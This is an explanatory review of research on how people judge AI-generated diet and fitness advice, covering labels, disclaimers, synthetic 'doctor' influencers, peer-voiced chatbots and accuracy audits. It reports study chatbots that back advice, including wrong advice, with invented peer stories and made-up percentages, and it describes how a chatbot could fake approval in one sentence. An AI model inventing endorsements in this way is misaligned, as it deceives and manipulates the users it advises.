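Suppose they accept 90 percent of advice that fits their expectations and 60 percent of advice that does not. If 70 percent of correct advice and 40 percent of incorrect advice fits, their discrimination is 9 points. If most of the errors are popular myths, so that 80 percent of incorrect advice fits, their discrimination falls to −3 points, meaning they accept incorrect advice slightly more often than correct advice.

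Many of a chatbot's errors may well be popular myths, because it learned from text that often repeats popular beliefs about food. A user would be wary of odd advice, such as to eat a stone a day, but not of advice that eggs are fine for everyone if she already thinks so. Landrum and colleagues used only accurate advice, so their results show that intuition leads people to undervalue some good advice, but not how much bad advice it leads them to accept.

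### Readers who distrust doctors

In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people who were sceptical of medicine responded more as the machine heuristic predicts. The researchers measured this scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more sceptical people were, the more competent they considered the AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18). Scepticism did not correlate significantly with how competent they considered the human nurse or ChatGPT, but sceptics rated the human nurse as less benevolent.

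Landrum and colleagues suggest that an AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it seems medically knowledgeable but independent of the medical profession. ChatGPT is equally independent but has no medical title. People who ask a program their own questions may also feel they have worked out the answer themselves, although participants in this experiment only read other people's conversations.

The effect of scepticism is small. On average, participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.60 out of 7 and the AI nurse's at 4.82. If the published correlations hold across the whole range of scepticism, each standard deviation of scepticism narrows that gap by about 0.35 points. The average ratings would be equal only among people more than two standard deviations above the average in scepticism, and few people are that sceptical. The analysis was also exploratory, which makes it more likely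 that the pattern arose by chance.

If the pattern is real, it matters more for readers who are sceptical of doctors, because they may have no physician to contradict a chatbot's mistake. Landrum and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical sceptics more often lacked a regular doctor and delayed visits. For these readers, the realistic alternative to AI advice may be their own judgment or a home remedy. Whether trusting the AI more would harm or help them depends on whether its advice is right more often than those alternatives.

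### Advice with no identifiable sender

Readers also learn from an AI label that no particular person is vouching for the advice. In *Who do we follow online*, Li and Shi (2025) studied how much that matters, using 810 online participants. Each read a short weight-management post about exercise timing or 16:8 fasting, in which people eat only within an eight-hour window. They had to imagine it came from one of eight senders: a parent, a friend, a colleague, a doctor they had met, a health influencer, a news agency, Wikipedia or an AI chatbot.

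Li and Shi grouped the chatbot with Wikipedia as sources without an identifiable author. Before statistical adjustment, 51 percent of people in that group intended to follow the advice or leaned towards doing so, compared with 64 percent of those who imagined an identifiable sender. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds and habits, the gaps were 11 to 17 points. Among the identifiable senders, parents, friends and colleagues had more influence than professional sources (70 percent compared with 59 percent before adjustment).

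The published comparison groups the chatbot with Wikipedia, which people may treat quite differently, so it cannot show how the chatbot did on its own. It also groups doctors with influencers and news agencies, so it does not show that people would rather follow a friend than a doctor. A friend is also easier to imagine as the sender than a chatbot is. Participants can picture a friend's face and recall whether the friend's past advice was good, but a chatbot does not normally send unrequested posts about fasting.

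The chatbot and Wikipedia gained no measurable advantage from having no visible persuader. Li and Shi found no evidence that participants felt less manipulated by them, although some researchers expect people to resist a sender who seems to want something from them, which should favour a source with no obvious motive. Participants found the chatbot and Wikipedia less credible, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in willingness to follow the advice. People may also want someone they could question or blame if the advice goes wrong, though the experiment didn't measure this.

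An identifiable sender made people more willing to follow the advice without making the advice any better. Some participants read that 16:8 fasting is good for health, while others read that it is not. A friend could be persuasive when arguing for either claim, even though only one can be true.

Together with the WhatsApp messages in König and colleagues' study, these results suggest how AI advice might gain influence as it spreads. For example, a man might ask a chatbot about fasting, find the answer sensible and send it to his sister without mentioning where he got it. She would see her brother's name on the message and no AI label. If she responds like Li and Shi's participants, she will be more willing to follow the advice than if she had read it in the chatbot's window.

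### Disclaimers and risk messages

Unlike a source label, which only names the author, a disclaimer warns that the author may be wrong. In October 2023, a German experiment tested such a warning with 508 adults. All read an accurate exchange between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

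The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Trust in the chatbot was about 0.14 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer, the same as the difference for König's label. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a drop of 0.3 standard deviations, but not one of 0.14. Its result, like König's, is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

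Failure to notice the warning explains only part of this. In a later check, 55 percent of participants answered incorrectly about the warning, but the effects remained insignificant when the researchers excluded those participants. The information may also have seemed so reasonable that nobody thought about its source. Trust was much more strongly associated with people's existing opinions of chatbots than with the warning. A general warning adds little to the evidence someone has from using a chatbot successfully for a year.

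Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found a clear effect from a far more demanding warning. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. Four groups went through a series of cards, each of which named a risk of language models, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. They had to wait five seconds on each card and then rate its importance. The fifth group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot, including one about healthy eating.

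General trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about the risks of AI in general. Additional cards explaining how a language model produces errors had no clear effect. Because every group saw at least the short disclaimer, the experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer has any effect on its own.

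The cards did not make people feel better able to decide when to use a chatbot. Confidence in that decision averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In written comments, many participants said they would verify important information, but they rarely specified what they would check or how. Some doubted that the examples applied to them, including one who said they paid for a better version of ChatGPT.

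The warnings also did not affect all uses equally. People who had seen the cards were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability or chronic condition. For advice on eating, exercise and sleep, the shift was smaller and not significant. Its confidence interval (from a drop of 0.30 standard deviations to a rise of 0.09) includes effects as large as those for the medical tasks, so the true effect may be just as large. A real difference is plausible, though, because people may reasonably think that a poor breakfast suggestion does less harm than a wrong dose. Our reader's question about eggs is both medical and dietary, but she may well treat it as only dietary.

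The cards had the greatest effect on trust among people who knew least about AI. In the group without cards, these people trusted AI most and were the most confident about when to rely on it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Zhou and colleagues describe this as correcting misplaced trust. That is plausible, but they measured knowledge with only two quiz questions and did not test whether the cards helped anyone judge a particular answer more accurately.

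### Labels on true and false advice

The experiments described so far used accurate advice or measured trust in AI in general, so they cannot show whether a label helps people tell true advice from false. In 2024, a Chinese experiment with 433 participants tested a label on both true and false claims. Each participant rated eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, on topics such as whether certain foods cause cancer. GPT-4 wrote four of the posts from health rumours and four from expert corrections of those rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

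The notice reduced the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 on a five-point scale and increased the credibility of false ones, apparently by more, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Both changes narrowed the gap between true and false posts, so the notice made readers worse at telling them apart.

The researchers explain this by combining the two predictions about machines. They suggest that the label makes a false but factual-sounding claim seem objective, as the machine heuristic predicts. A true post relies on a reasoned explanation, which they suggest readers are less willing to accept from AI because they see it as cold and mechanical. This account fits the data, but the researchers proposed it after their own predictions had failed and did not measure whether readers thought this way.

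A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had used a pretest to select true posts that readers found credible (rated above 3.5) and false posts that they doubted (rated between 1.5 and 2.5). If an unfamiliar red notice led people to give more cautious ratings, scores for both kinds of post would move towards the middle of the scale, which is the pattern the researchers found. The label would then weaken readers' justified doubts about false claims without giving those claims any special authority.

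Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, did not find the same reversal in belief. Their 800 Chinese participants rated accurate and inaccurate health news and advertisements, with or without a small AI label in the lower left corner. People found the accurate items more credible, and the label made no overall difference to perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. However, its effect on sharing differed between accurate and inaccurate items, and people were slightly more willing to share inaccurate items when they were labelled.

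Differences in how the labels were designed and shown might explain why only one of the two experiments found a reversal in belief. A favourable national attitude to AI cannot explain it, because both experiments took place in China. A red notice above the text is harder to miss than a small one in the corner, and people who see posts with and without a notice side by side, as in the Weibo experiment, are more likely to wonder what it means. Li and Yang's comparison is also weaker than a fully randomised one, because they recruited all the participants who saw labels before recruiting those who did not.

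An AI label did not help people separate true health claims from false ones in either experiment. This is understandable, since the words "generated by AI" give readers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. A notice of what the chatbot's answer about eggs had left out would be more useful, but a person or a program would first have to recognise the omission.

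## AI-generated advice that comes with a face, followers or a peer's voice

A chatbot's answer about eggs has no face or like count in the chat window, but AI advice can gain social cues in several ways. Someone can turn the answer into a script, have an AI-generated presenter in a white coat read it, and post the video to an account with half a million followers. A developer can make the chatbot talk like a fellow patient. Even a reader who sees only the text may trust it because everyone she knows uses the same chatbot. Researchers have only begun to test how much difference these cues make.

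### Synthetic doctors, monks and grandmothers

For *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life impacting industries*, staff at the British marketing agency Hallam looked for signs of AI in 1,198 top TikTok results for 25 search terms. They saw such signs in 44 percent of "fitness" videos and 24 percent of "nutrition tips" videos. The average across five health terms was 40 percent, largely because 42 of the first 50 "health tips" videos showed signs of AI. The top AI videos averaged 2.5 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*.

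Guardian journalists reviewed videos of this kind in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*. One video recommended Coca-Cola mixed with onion for pain. In another, an avatar claimed to have recommended a supplement to patients for years, but the journalists could find no evidence that the product existed.

Hallam's figures measure the use of AI, not the number of fake doctors. The reviewers judged by eye and ear, counting generated music, caption styles and repetitive scripts as signs of AI. A real physiotherapist's video with a generated soundtrack could therefore count as AI, while a convincing fake could go unnoticed. TikTok objected that the agency has commercial interests and that its findings do not reflect the platform accurately.

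The AI videos averaged fewer likes than the others (44,500 against 69,400) but slightly more shares (7,856 against 7,221). That is about 18 shares for every 100 likes, compared with 10 for the others. These averages combine health with subjects such as banking and voting. AI videos were most common in health, so the difference could arise because people share health tips more often than videos on the other subjects.

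*From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes 250 AI-made Instagram profiles that give health advice. They had 53.7 million followers in total, counting people once for each profile they followed. Only 25 of the characters could pass for health professionals. By main type, 94 were "holistic" experts, 82 offered "ancestral wisdom" as monks or traditional healers, 61 were wise old people, usually in the countryside, and 13 were religious figures.

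Most of these characters therefore appeal to experience or tradition more than to medical training. "Lucía La Cruz", a Latina grandmother, recommends chilli sauce with lemon on an empty stomach for weight loss. "Nonna Sofia" credits fasting for Sardinians' long lives. Unlike a real grandmother who had kept to a diet for decades and would at least know how it had worked for her, an invented one has no result to report, so her script could be the same whether or not the diet works. The characters' creators usually have a reason to make the story appealing, since 224 of the 250 profiles linked to something for sale.

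These accounts can also distort the signs of approval beneath their posts. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) covers 232 Facebook accounts with 81.5 million followers. Of those accounts, 36.2 percent published videos of AI characters posing as doctors. One character claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells and told viewers to comment "NATURAL" if they wanted an e-book. The comments filled up with that word, so someone who arrives later sees a busy discussion, even though many of the commenters were only asking for a free book.

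An AI-generated doctor can now display a badge meant to confirm a poster's identity, along with the credentials and large following that teenagers looked for in the study by Raeside and colleagues. Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026) identifies 25 AI characters with the paid badge on Instagram, which together have more than five million followers and 389 million views. Meta normally asks for photo identification, but in some cases it accepts an account's activity instead, such as how long the account has used its name. The operator of one account was willing to sell it for $30,000 or more. The buyer would also get its followers, so the person now writing an account's advice may not be the one who attracted its following.

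Other accounts copy real people. For Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), fact-checkers took a few hours to find 18 TikTok accounts with AI doctors, most with several hundred thousand followers. Some imitated real physicians, including a weight-loss doctor, and the accounts generally carried no AI label, although TikTok requires one. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes a fake version of a real professor giving advice on the menopause, which is not the professor's field. A viewer who checks the name of a copied doctor will find a real one, and may then trust the video more.

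Dupré (2026) reports in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* that companies advertise apps on TikTok with synthetic images of crying women. The products include trackers for people who take GLP-1 drugs, which are used for weight loss. A real person gives up some dignity by crying in front of strangers, which is partly why it looks sincere, but companies can generate these images without anyone having to do that.

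### Whether a generated face persuades

Views and followers measure how many people a video reaches, not how many believe it, but some viewers do believe. Indicator's *AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes a health writer who warned a relative about the claims of "Dr. Valentine", an AI character in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers. The relative replied that Dr. Valentine was a doctor and the writer was not. Viewers can also be suspicious of the wrong thing. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026) quotes an Instagram user who was puzzled by an AI-generated Amish woman because they thought the Amish could not use electricity.

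Such cases cannot show how often a generated face makes people believe advice they would otherwise reject. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* (2026) reports that people found virtual influencers less authentic and trustworthy than human ones in some studies, but engaged with both about equally in others. Engagement is a poor measure of belief, since people may follow a virtual trainer out of curiosity.

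Part of the difficulty is defining authenticity for a trainer who does not exist. An invented trainer cannot be authentic if the word means being true to oneself, as it does in the review by Jenkins and colleagues. *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers* (2026) instead treats authenticity as the audience's judgment of whether an influencer's identity, conduct and endorsements fit together. A synthetic trainer can do well by that standard, because the people who run the account control everything he appears to do and no stranger can photograph him breaking his diet.

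AI presenters may influence viewers even when they know the presenter is artificial. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated video shaped viewers' beliefs even after a warning that it was synthetic. The paper itself uses AI presenters to correct false health beliefs, so a persuasive generated face can also be used to give accurate advice. Dressing the fake doctors in white coats may help less than their creators hope, since expertise made little difference in the review by Simmonds and colleagues.

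### Telling AI replies from human ones

Someone on a health forum can delete the disclaimer from a chatbot's reply and post it as their own. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested whether readers would notice. They took questions about diabetes and back pain from a Reddit forum, along with replies by medical professionals whom the moderators had verified. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote alternative replies in the role of a doctor. Each of 252 British adults read three replies about one of the two conditions and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one.

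Participants averaged 1.42 correct judgments out of three for diabetes, which is no better than the 1.5 expected from guessing, and 2.02 for back pain. About half had the condition in question or lived with someone who did, but neither this experience nor a short training exercise on typical features of AI text, such as repetition, made a significant difference. Shulman and colleagues used only three questions for each condition, so the gap between diabetes and back pain may reflect those particular replies.

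Participants' comments suggest that they were misled by warmth, which they took as a sign of authenticity. Of the 114 people who commented on human qualities in the AI-written replies, 29 saw emotion in a diabetes reply and only one saw it in a back-pain reply. One participant described "a closeness and a certain intimacy to the language used". A language model can produce warm writing about diabetes without any personal experience of the disease.

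Relying on forum members to identify AI advice is risky. Shulman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people correctly classified about 65 percent of chatbot replies to health questions and 65 percent of human ones. If forum members did equally well and chatbots wrote 20 of every 100 replies, members would flag 13 of the chatbot replies but also 28 of the 80 human ones. About two thirds of the flagged replies would be human, so some sincere patients would be wrongly accused of being chatbots.

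In the same study, 60.3 percent of participants agreed that it would help to know what other people think of health advice they receive online. A like count seems to provide this information. When someone posts a chatbot's reply on a forum, the forum adds a like count and the name of an apparent author.

### What labels do to likes and to unlabelled images

Labelling posts as AI-made could reduce their approval, even if readers learn nothing about accuracy from the label. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* summarises research from the University of Southern California that combined eight experiments with data on about 1.1 million TikTok posts. When people knew that a creator had used AI, they gave a post 7 to 8 percent fewer likes. They also felt less connected to the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. The research covered social media content in general,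 so the effect may differ for health advice.

A loss of that size would hardly weaken the endorsement cue. With an AI label, the omelette post with 12,000 likes might have received 900 fewer. The next visitor would still see more than 11,000 likes and couldn't know that the label had reduced the count.

Labels on some images may also affect how people see the rest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts, six of which had AI-generated or AI-altered images. They measured authenticity by asking whether the events pictured had really happened, not whether the poster was sincere. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. People who had seen labels also rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large.

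That increase is helpful when the unlabelled images are real. On a platform where many AI images have no label, it could make the unlabelled ones more believable. If an unlabelled AI image gained 0.054 standard deviations (a fifth of 0.27), and a share x of AI images carried labels, the average change in their perceived authenticity would be

−0.27x + 0.054(1 − x).

This is zero when x = 1/6, so if platforms labelled fewer than one AI image in six, labels would on balance make AI images look more real. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people who rarely see a label may not conclude much from its absence. The posts in the experiment were also not about health. But incomplete labelling could falsely reassure someone trying to judge an unlabelled video of a doctor.

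### Chatbots that speak as peers

A chatbot can also offer social cues in its own text. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women come from the communities they serve and support mothers and newborns, often with limited training. The researchers mocked up four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices, each with its own name and picture. The table shows how each chatbot answered a question about when to give the tuberculosis vaccine, and how often the workers preferred it.

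| Voice | Answer about the vaccine, in brief | Times preferred, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Give it at birth | 22 |
| What peers do | 84 percent of health workers in your area give it at birth | 36 |
| A peer's story | Radhika, a health worker in your area, said to give it at birth | 53 |
| Health department | Official guidelines say to give it at birth | 11 |

Each worker saw the four chatbots in two pairs and chose one from each pair. Workers preferred the chatbot that told a peer's story to each of the other three by a wide margin. The order of the other three is less certain, because only about 20 workers compared each pair and their choices were not entirely consistent. Every worker who made the comparison chose the neutral chatbot over the one with an official voice, and the chatbot that described what peers do over the neutral one. Yet the published percentages imply that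 nine of 22 workers chose the official voice over the chatbot that described what peers do.

In interviews, many workers said they normally took questions to another health worker first. Supervisors could be far away or unkind, and one had scolded a woman in front of 15 colleagues over a typing error. The storytelling chatbot felt like a colleague who wouldn't judge them, and some said they could ask it about menstruation or family planning. They found the official voice strict and long-winded. A few newer workers disagreed. One said she didn't yet know the colleagues in her area, so the department's guidelines were more useful to her.

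Wadhwa and colleagues then showed the workers correct and incorrect advice and asked whether they would follow it. The peer's story, the workers' favourite voice, was the least safe, because they accepted nearly all of the wrong advice presented that way. They were best at telling correct advice from incorrect when it came in the official voice. One woman said that when the friendly chatbot confirmed something she already did, she gave "a quick yes" without stopping to think. Another said the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew, which was how she caught a mistake.

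This result doesn't justify giving every health chatbot an official voice. The voice seems to have worked by reminding the workers of their training. Our reader with high cholesterol has no such training, so an official tone might only trigger the authority heuristic and make her accept wrong advice more readily. The workers also have a reason to read the health department's guidelines carefully, because it has authority over them, and most patients don't have that reason.

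The study has other limits. It included only 61 women, none of whom had used a chatbot based on a language model. The questions covered topics such as vaccination, breastfeeding and childbirth, but not diet or fitness advice for the general public. The researchers wrote the answers and showed each one as a still image. They suggest that messages about what peers do have more influence in conversation than in text messages or posters, where a review of 89 trials found little effect on average. But no participant talked with a chatbot, so the results cannot confirm this.

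The design illustrates how easily a chatbot can back its advice with invented support. Radhika's endorsement and the 84 percent figure were fictional, as the researchers told participants afterwards. The same chatbots attached similar endorsements to wrong answers, including a made-up claim that 81 percent of health workers stopped recommending a hospital birth when the family objected.

A chatbot could do the same with eggs by writing that most women on statins eat an egg a day, or that Maria, who is 54, did so for a year and her cholesterol stayed the same. The first claim resembles the percentages of believers that influenced people in experiments by Traberg and colleagues, although like counts did not. The second offers a named person with a story, much like the influencer's post. On social media, faking approval requires buying likes or building an account, and a suspicious reader can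 at least look at who commented. In a private chat, a chatbot can fake it in one sentence, and no other readers are there to object.

### The popularity of the chatbot itself

ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users by early 2025, but its popularity is weak evidence that it gives good diet advice. Most of those people use it for other things, such as emails and homework, and those who do ask about food can seldom tell whether the answer was right. A high app store rating has the same limitation. A reader might reasonably think that so many people would not use a chatbot that gave bad advice, which is an example of the bandwagon heuristic. Popularity, like good writing, may help someone choose between chatbots, but it can't help her decide which of one chatbot's answers to believe.

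Researchers have hardly tested how popularity affects trust in chatbots. In a master's thesis, *The Role of Social Proof in Electronic Word-of-Mouth*, Schneider showed 326 people many positive or many negative reviews of either an AI chatbot or an ordinary app. Positive reviews led to more trust, and people with more trust were more inclined to adopt the product. The effect was about the same for both products, so people seem to apply their usual shopping habits to AI. However, Schneider did not vary the number of reviews or ask about health advice.

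Evidence on brand familiarity is no stronger. Landrum and colleagues compared ChatGPT with an unknown "AI nurse", but they described only the nurse as medically trained, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fame. To isolate it, researchers would have to present the same diet advice under a famous name and an unfamiliar one, and describe both programs the same way.

### Likes on AI-written advice

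The experiment that comes closest to testing AI advice and likes together was about health misinformation. In *From Doubt to Action*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined high or low social endorsement with an AI-generated comment that supported or rejected a false health claim on social media. They measured whether participants intended to look for more information, not whether they believed the claim.

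When people trusted the AI and endorsement was low, a comment rejecting the claim made them think more carefully, which increased their intention to look further. The comment had little effect on people who distrusted the AI. Visible approval from a crowd may make people less receptive to a correction, but the result could also be due to chance, since it depends on a particular combination of comment, endorsement and trust. Xiao and colleagues also found that when both trust and endorsement were low, a comment supporting the false claim could make people think harder, perhaps because they became suspicious.

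No published experiment appears to have varied the number of likes on AI-written diet or fitness advice. The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to expect a small positive effect, since likes helped non-expert sources more than expert ones, and many accounts that post AI advice have no real expertise. But if readers know that AI wrote the post, they might think the likes are fake too, or might already trust AI enough to ignore them.

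An experiment on this question would need to be large. Suppose likes raise the credibility of human-written posts by 0.2 standard deviations and that of AI-written posts by 0.1. If each participant rated one post, researchers would need about 12,500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between those effects. Fewer would be enough if each person rated several posts. Including both correct and incorrect advice would also show whether likes make people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect.

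## How accurate AI diet and fitness advice is

To judge whether people trust a chatbot too much, you have to know how often it is right, but no chatbot has one fixed accuracy rate. The rate depends partly on what people ask. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 50 percent of leading questions, such as which tea flushes out cholesterol fastest, and to 10 percent of neutral ones. If one question in five is leading, 18 percent of its answers will be bad, and if half are leading, 30 percent will be. The rate also changes when a company replaces the model behind the chatbot, and it depends on whether graders count an answer as wrong when every sentence is true but a warning is missing.

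### An audit designed to provoke errors

Some of the worst figures come from the audit that found chatbot answers hard to read, which Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. According to BMJ Group, an answer was "problematic" if it could plausibly steer a layperson towards an ineffective treatment, or harm someone who followed it without professional guidance.

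By that standard, 49.6 percent of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6 percent that were highly problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, also gives an average z-score for each topic. A z-score measures how far a result lies from a reference value, and here a positive score means worse answers. Answers were best on vaccines (−2.57) and cancer (−2.12), worse on stem cells (+1.25) and athletic performance (+3.74), and worst on nutrition (+4.35). These scores can't be converted into a percentage of problematic nutrition answers, but that percentage was presumably higher than the overall 49.6 percent.

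The chatbots also did badly when the researchers asked them for scientific references. The median completeness score was 40 percent, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 20 to 67 percent. The chatbots invented some references, and none produced a fully accurate list.

Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. If the audit contained equal numbers of each, 32 percent of the open answers and 7 percent of the closed ones were highly problematic. Jeukendrup, a co-author of the audit, explains in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that a model with more freedom has more room to speculate and give unsupported advice. But a list also contains more items that could be wrong. If each item had a 7 percent chance of being highly problematic, independently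 of the others, about 30 percent of five-item lists would contain at least one such item. The chatbots may therefore have been just as reliable per item when they wrote lists, although a reader who received a list would still have been more likely to get highly problematic advice.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice, so the figure of one half does not describe ordinary use. They acknowledge that this design may have overstated the problem. Jeukendrup defends it by arguing that real people also ask questions shaped by fear, headlines and what they already believe. That is a good reason to test such questions, but the audit did not measure how often people ask them. Companies had also replaced the models by the time the audit appeared, so its results are better evidence of how chatbots can fail than of how often they fail now.

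### Newer chatbots and plainer questions

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with more ordinary questions. They wrote 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, based on what people ask on health websites, forums and search engines. In May 2026 they put each question once to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Five raters with training in clinical nutrition judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

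The raters considered 47 of the 290 answers (16 percent) potentially unsafe. DeepSeek gave six of these answers, ChatGPT seven, Copilot eight, Gemini 12 and Doubao 14, but no difference between any two chatbots was statistically significant.

All 47 potentially unsafe answers came from 14 of the questions. The five chatbots gave 70 answers to those questions, so 67 percent were potentially unsafe, compared with none of the 220 answers to the other 44 questions and 16 percent of answers overall. A user's experience with a chatbot can therefore be misleading. Someone could ask easy questions for months, get safe answers every time and reasonably come to rely on the chatbot, then ask about a vegan diet in pregnancy, one of the subjects on which the raters found potentially unsafe answers.

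Chatbots may well have improved in the 15 months between the two studies, but the drop from 50 percent bad answers to 16 percent could also reflect the studies' different questions and different definitions of a bad answer. Asking current models the audit's 50 questions and grading the answers by the same rules would measure progress much better.

*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* (Sun, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found almost nothing plainly false in chatbots' answers. In April 2026, the researchers asked five chatbots 15 questions on behalf of a fictional 39-year-old woman preparing to run a marathon in four hours. They asked each chatbot every question ten times, which produced 750 answers, and used fast versions without extended reasoning. Their results list no "hard scientific errors", meaning clear violations of established consensus.

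The chatbots' numbers were less reassuring. In one question, the researchers asked for a fuelling plan for the race. The table shows the lowest and highest amounts of carbohydrate that each chatbot recommended across its ten answers, and the totals over four hours. The researchers compared these with a range of 30 to 90 grams an hour, or 120 to 360 grams over the race.

| Chatbot | Carbohydrate per hour | Carbohydrate over four hours |
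|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50–60 g | 200–240 g |
| ChatGPT | 30–90 g | 120–360 g |
| Claude | 30–90 g | 120–360 g |
| DeepSeek | 15–120 g | 60–480 g |
| Doubao | 5–145 g | 20–580 g |

These are extremes, so a typical answer may have been sensible. But a runner who asks once can't tell how much another answer would differ. One Doubao answer set a target of 115 to 145 grams an hour but gave a schedule of energy gels that supplied only 37.5 to 45.

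Other advice also changed from one conversation to the next. When the runner asked about trying a new supplement on race day, all ten of Doubao's answers advised testing it in training first, but only five of DeepSeek's did. Asking twice is therefore a useful check, because if the answers disagree, at least one is unreliable. However, a chatbot can also repeat the same mistake.

The ratings also depended on who did the grading. Sun and colleagues had two outside experts repeat the ratings. For scientific accuracy, one expert agreed with the researchers' final ratings 80 percent of the time and the other 85 percent. In 70 of 650 cases, the two experts agreed with each other but not with the researchers, so a different pair of graders might have reversed about one accuracy rating in nine.

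### Meal plans and training plans

Researchers led by the nutrition scientist Betül Bilen asked five free chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write three-day meal plans for four imagined 15-year-olds. The plans averaged about 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's, according to Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*. They were also generally too low in carbohydrate and too high in protein and fat.

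A gap of that size adds up to 4,900 calories over a week, or about two days' food for someone who needs 2,400 a day. A teenager would struggle to notice the shortfall without adding up the portions. Part of the gap could reflect the choices of the dietitian who set the standard, since two dietitians would also write different plans. But Bilen found that different chatbots often produced a similar imbalance, which makes it harder to dismiss as a difference in preference.

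An earlier example from USADA, the US Anti-Doping Agency, had a similar result. ChatGPT recommended less for an athlete than the 2,500 to 3,000 calories and 300 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day that a dietitian recommended. This was a single case, and the agency noted that a better prompt could have improved the answer.

There is less evidence on exercise programmes. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a review of earlier studies, gives some indication of chatbots' strengths and weaknesses, but mostly on what athletes eat. Chatbots did better on hydration for endurance events and on when to eat protein after exercise than on vitamin and mineral supplements or on athletes with disordered eating. The athletic performance questions in the *BMJ Open* audit are closer to training advice, and chatbots did worse on them than on any other topic except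 nutrition.

Neither source measures what happens when someone follows an AI-written programme. Graders can spot an instruction that is dangerous for almost anyone, such as doubling a beginner's running distance every week, but they cannot tell from the text whether a particular person will recover between sessions. Researchers would have to track people on the programme and record their fitness and injuries to find out.

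### False, incomplete or wrong for the person

Advice can be bad because it is false, incomplete, or sound for most people but wrong for the person who asked. An answer that presents an unreliable food as a dependable source of vitamin B12 is false. An answer about numb or tingling feet on a vegan diet may explain B12 correctly but leave out that the reader should see a doctor soon. A diet rich in beans and potatoes suits most people but can be dangerous for someone with advanced kidney disease, whose body may be unable to get rid of the potassium.

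Ambiguity seems to have been a bigger problem than outright falsehood in the 2026 tests. Zhou and colleagues report that many of the unsafe answers combined correct general information with dangerous ambiguity. These answers concerned pregnancy, kidney disease, infant feeding, thyroid disease, iodine from seaweed and selenium from Brazil nuts. A reader who checked every sentence of such an answer might find no errors. The same is true of the chatbot's answer about eggs, which fails because it doesn't mention diabetes.

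A chatbot may not mention a risk unless asked about risks, so readers who don't know to ask may not learn of it. In the marathon study, ChatGPT gave ten answers about supplements before the race, and none mentioned bone density or the harm from eating too little for one's training. It covered both in all ten answers to a direct question about nutritional risks for female runners.

A chatbot can also give the wrong advice because it knows too little about the person. Kirk, van Eijnatten and Camps (2023) point out in *Comparison of Answers between ChatGPT and Human Dieticians to Common Nutrition Questions* that users may not realise which details matter. Others may prefer not to mention them. Someone with an eating disorder might ask only for a low-calorie meal plan and get one that would be harmless to most adults. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) report in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*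 that the advice people with eating disorders get from chatbots could make their conditions worse.

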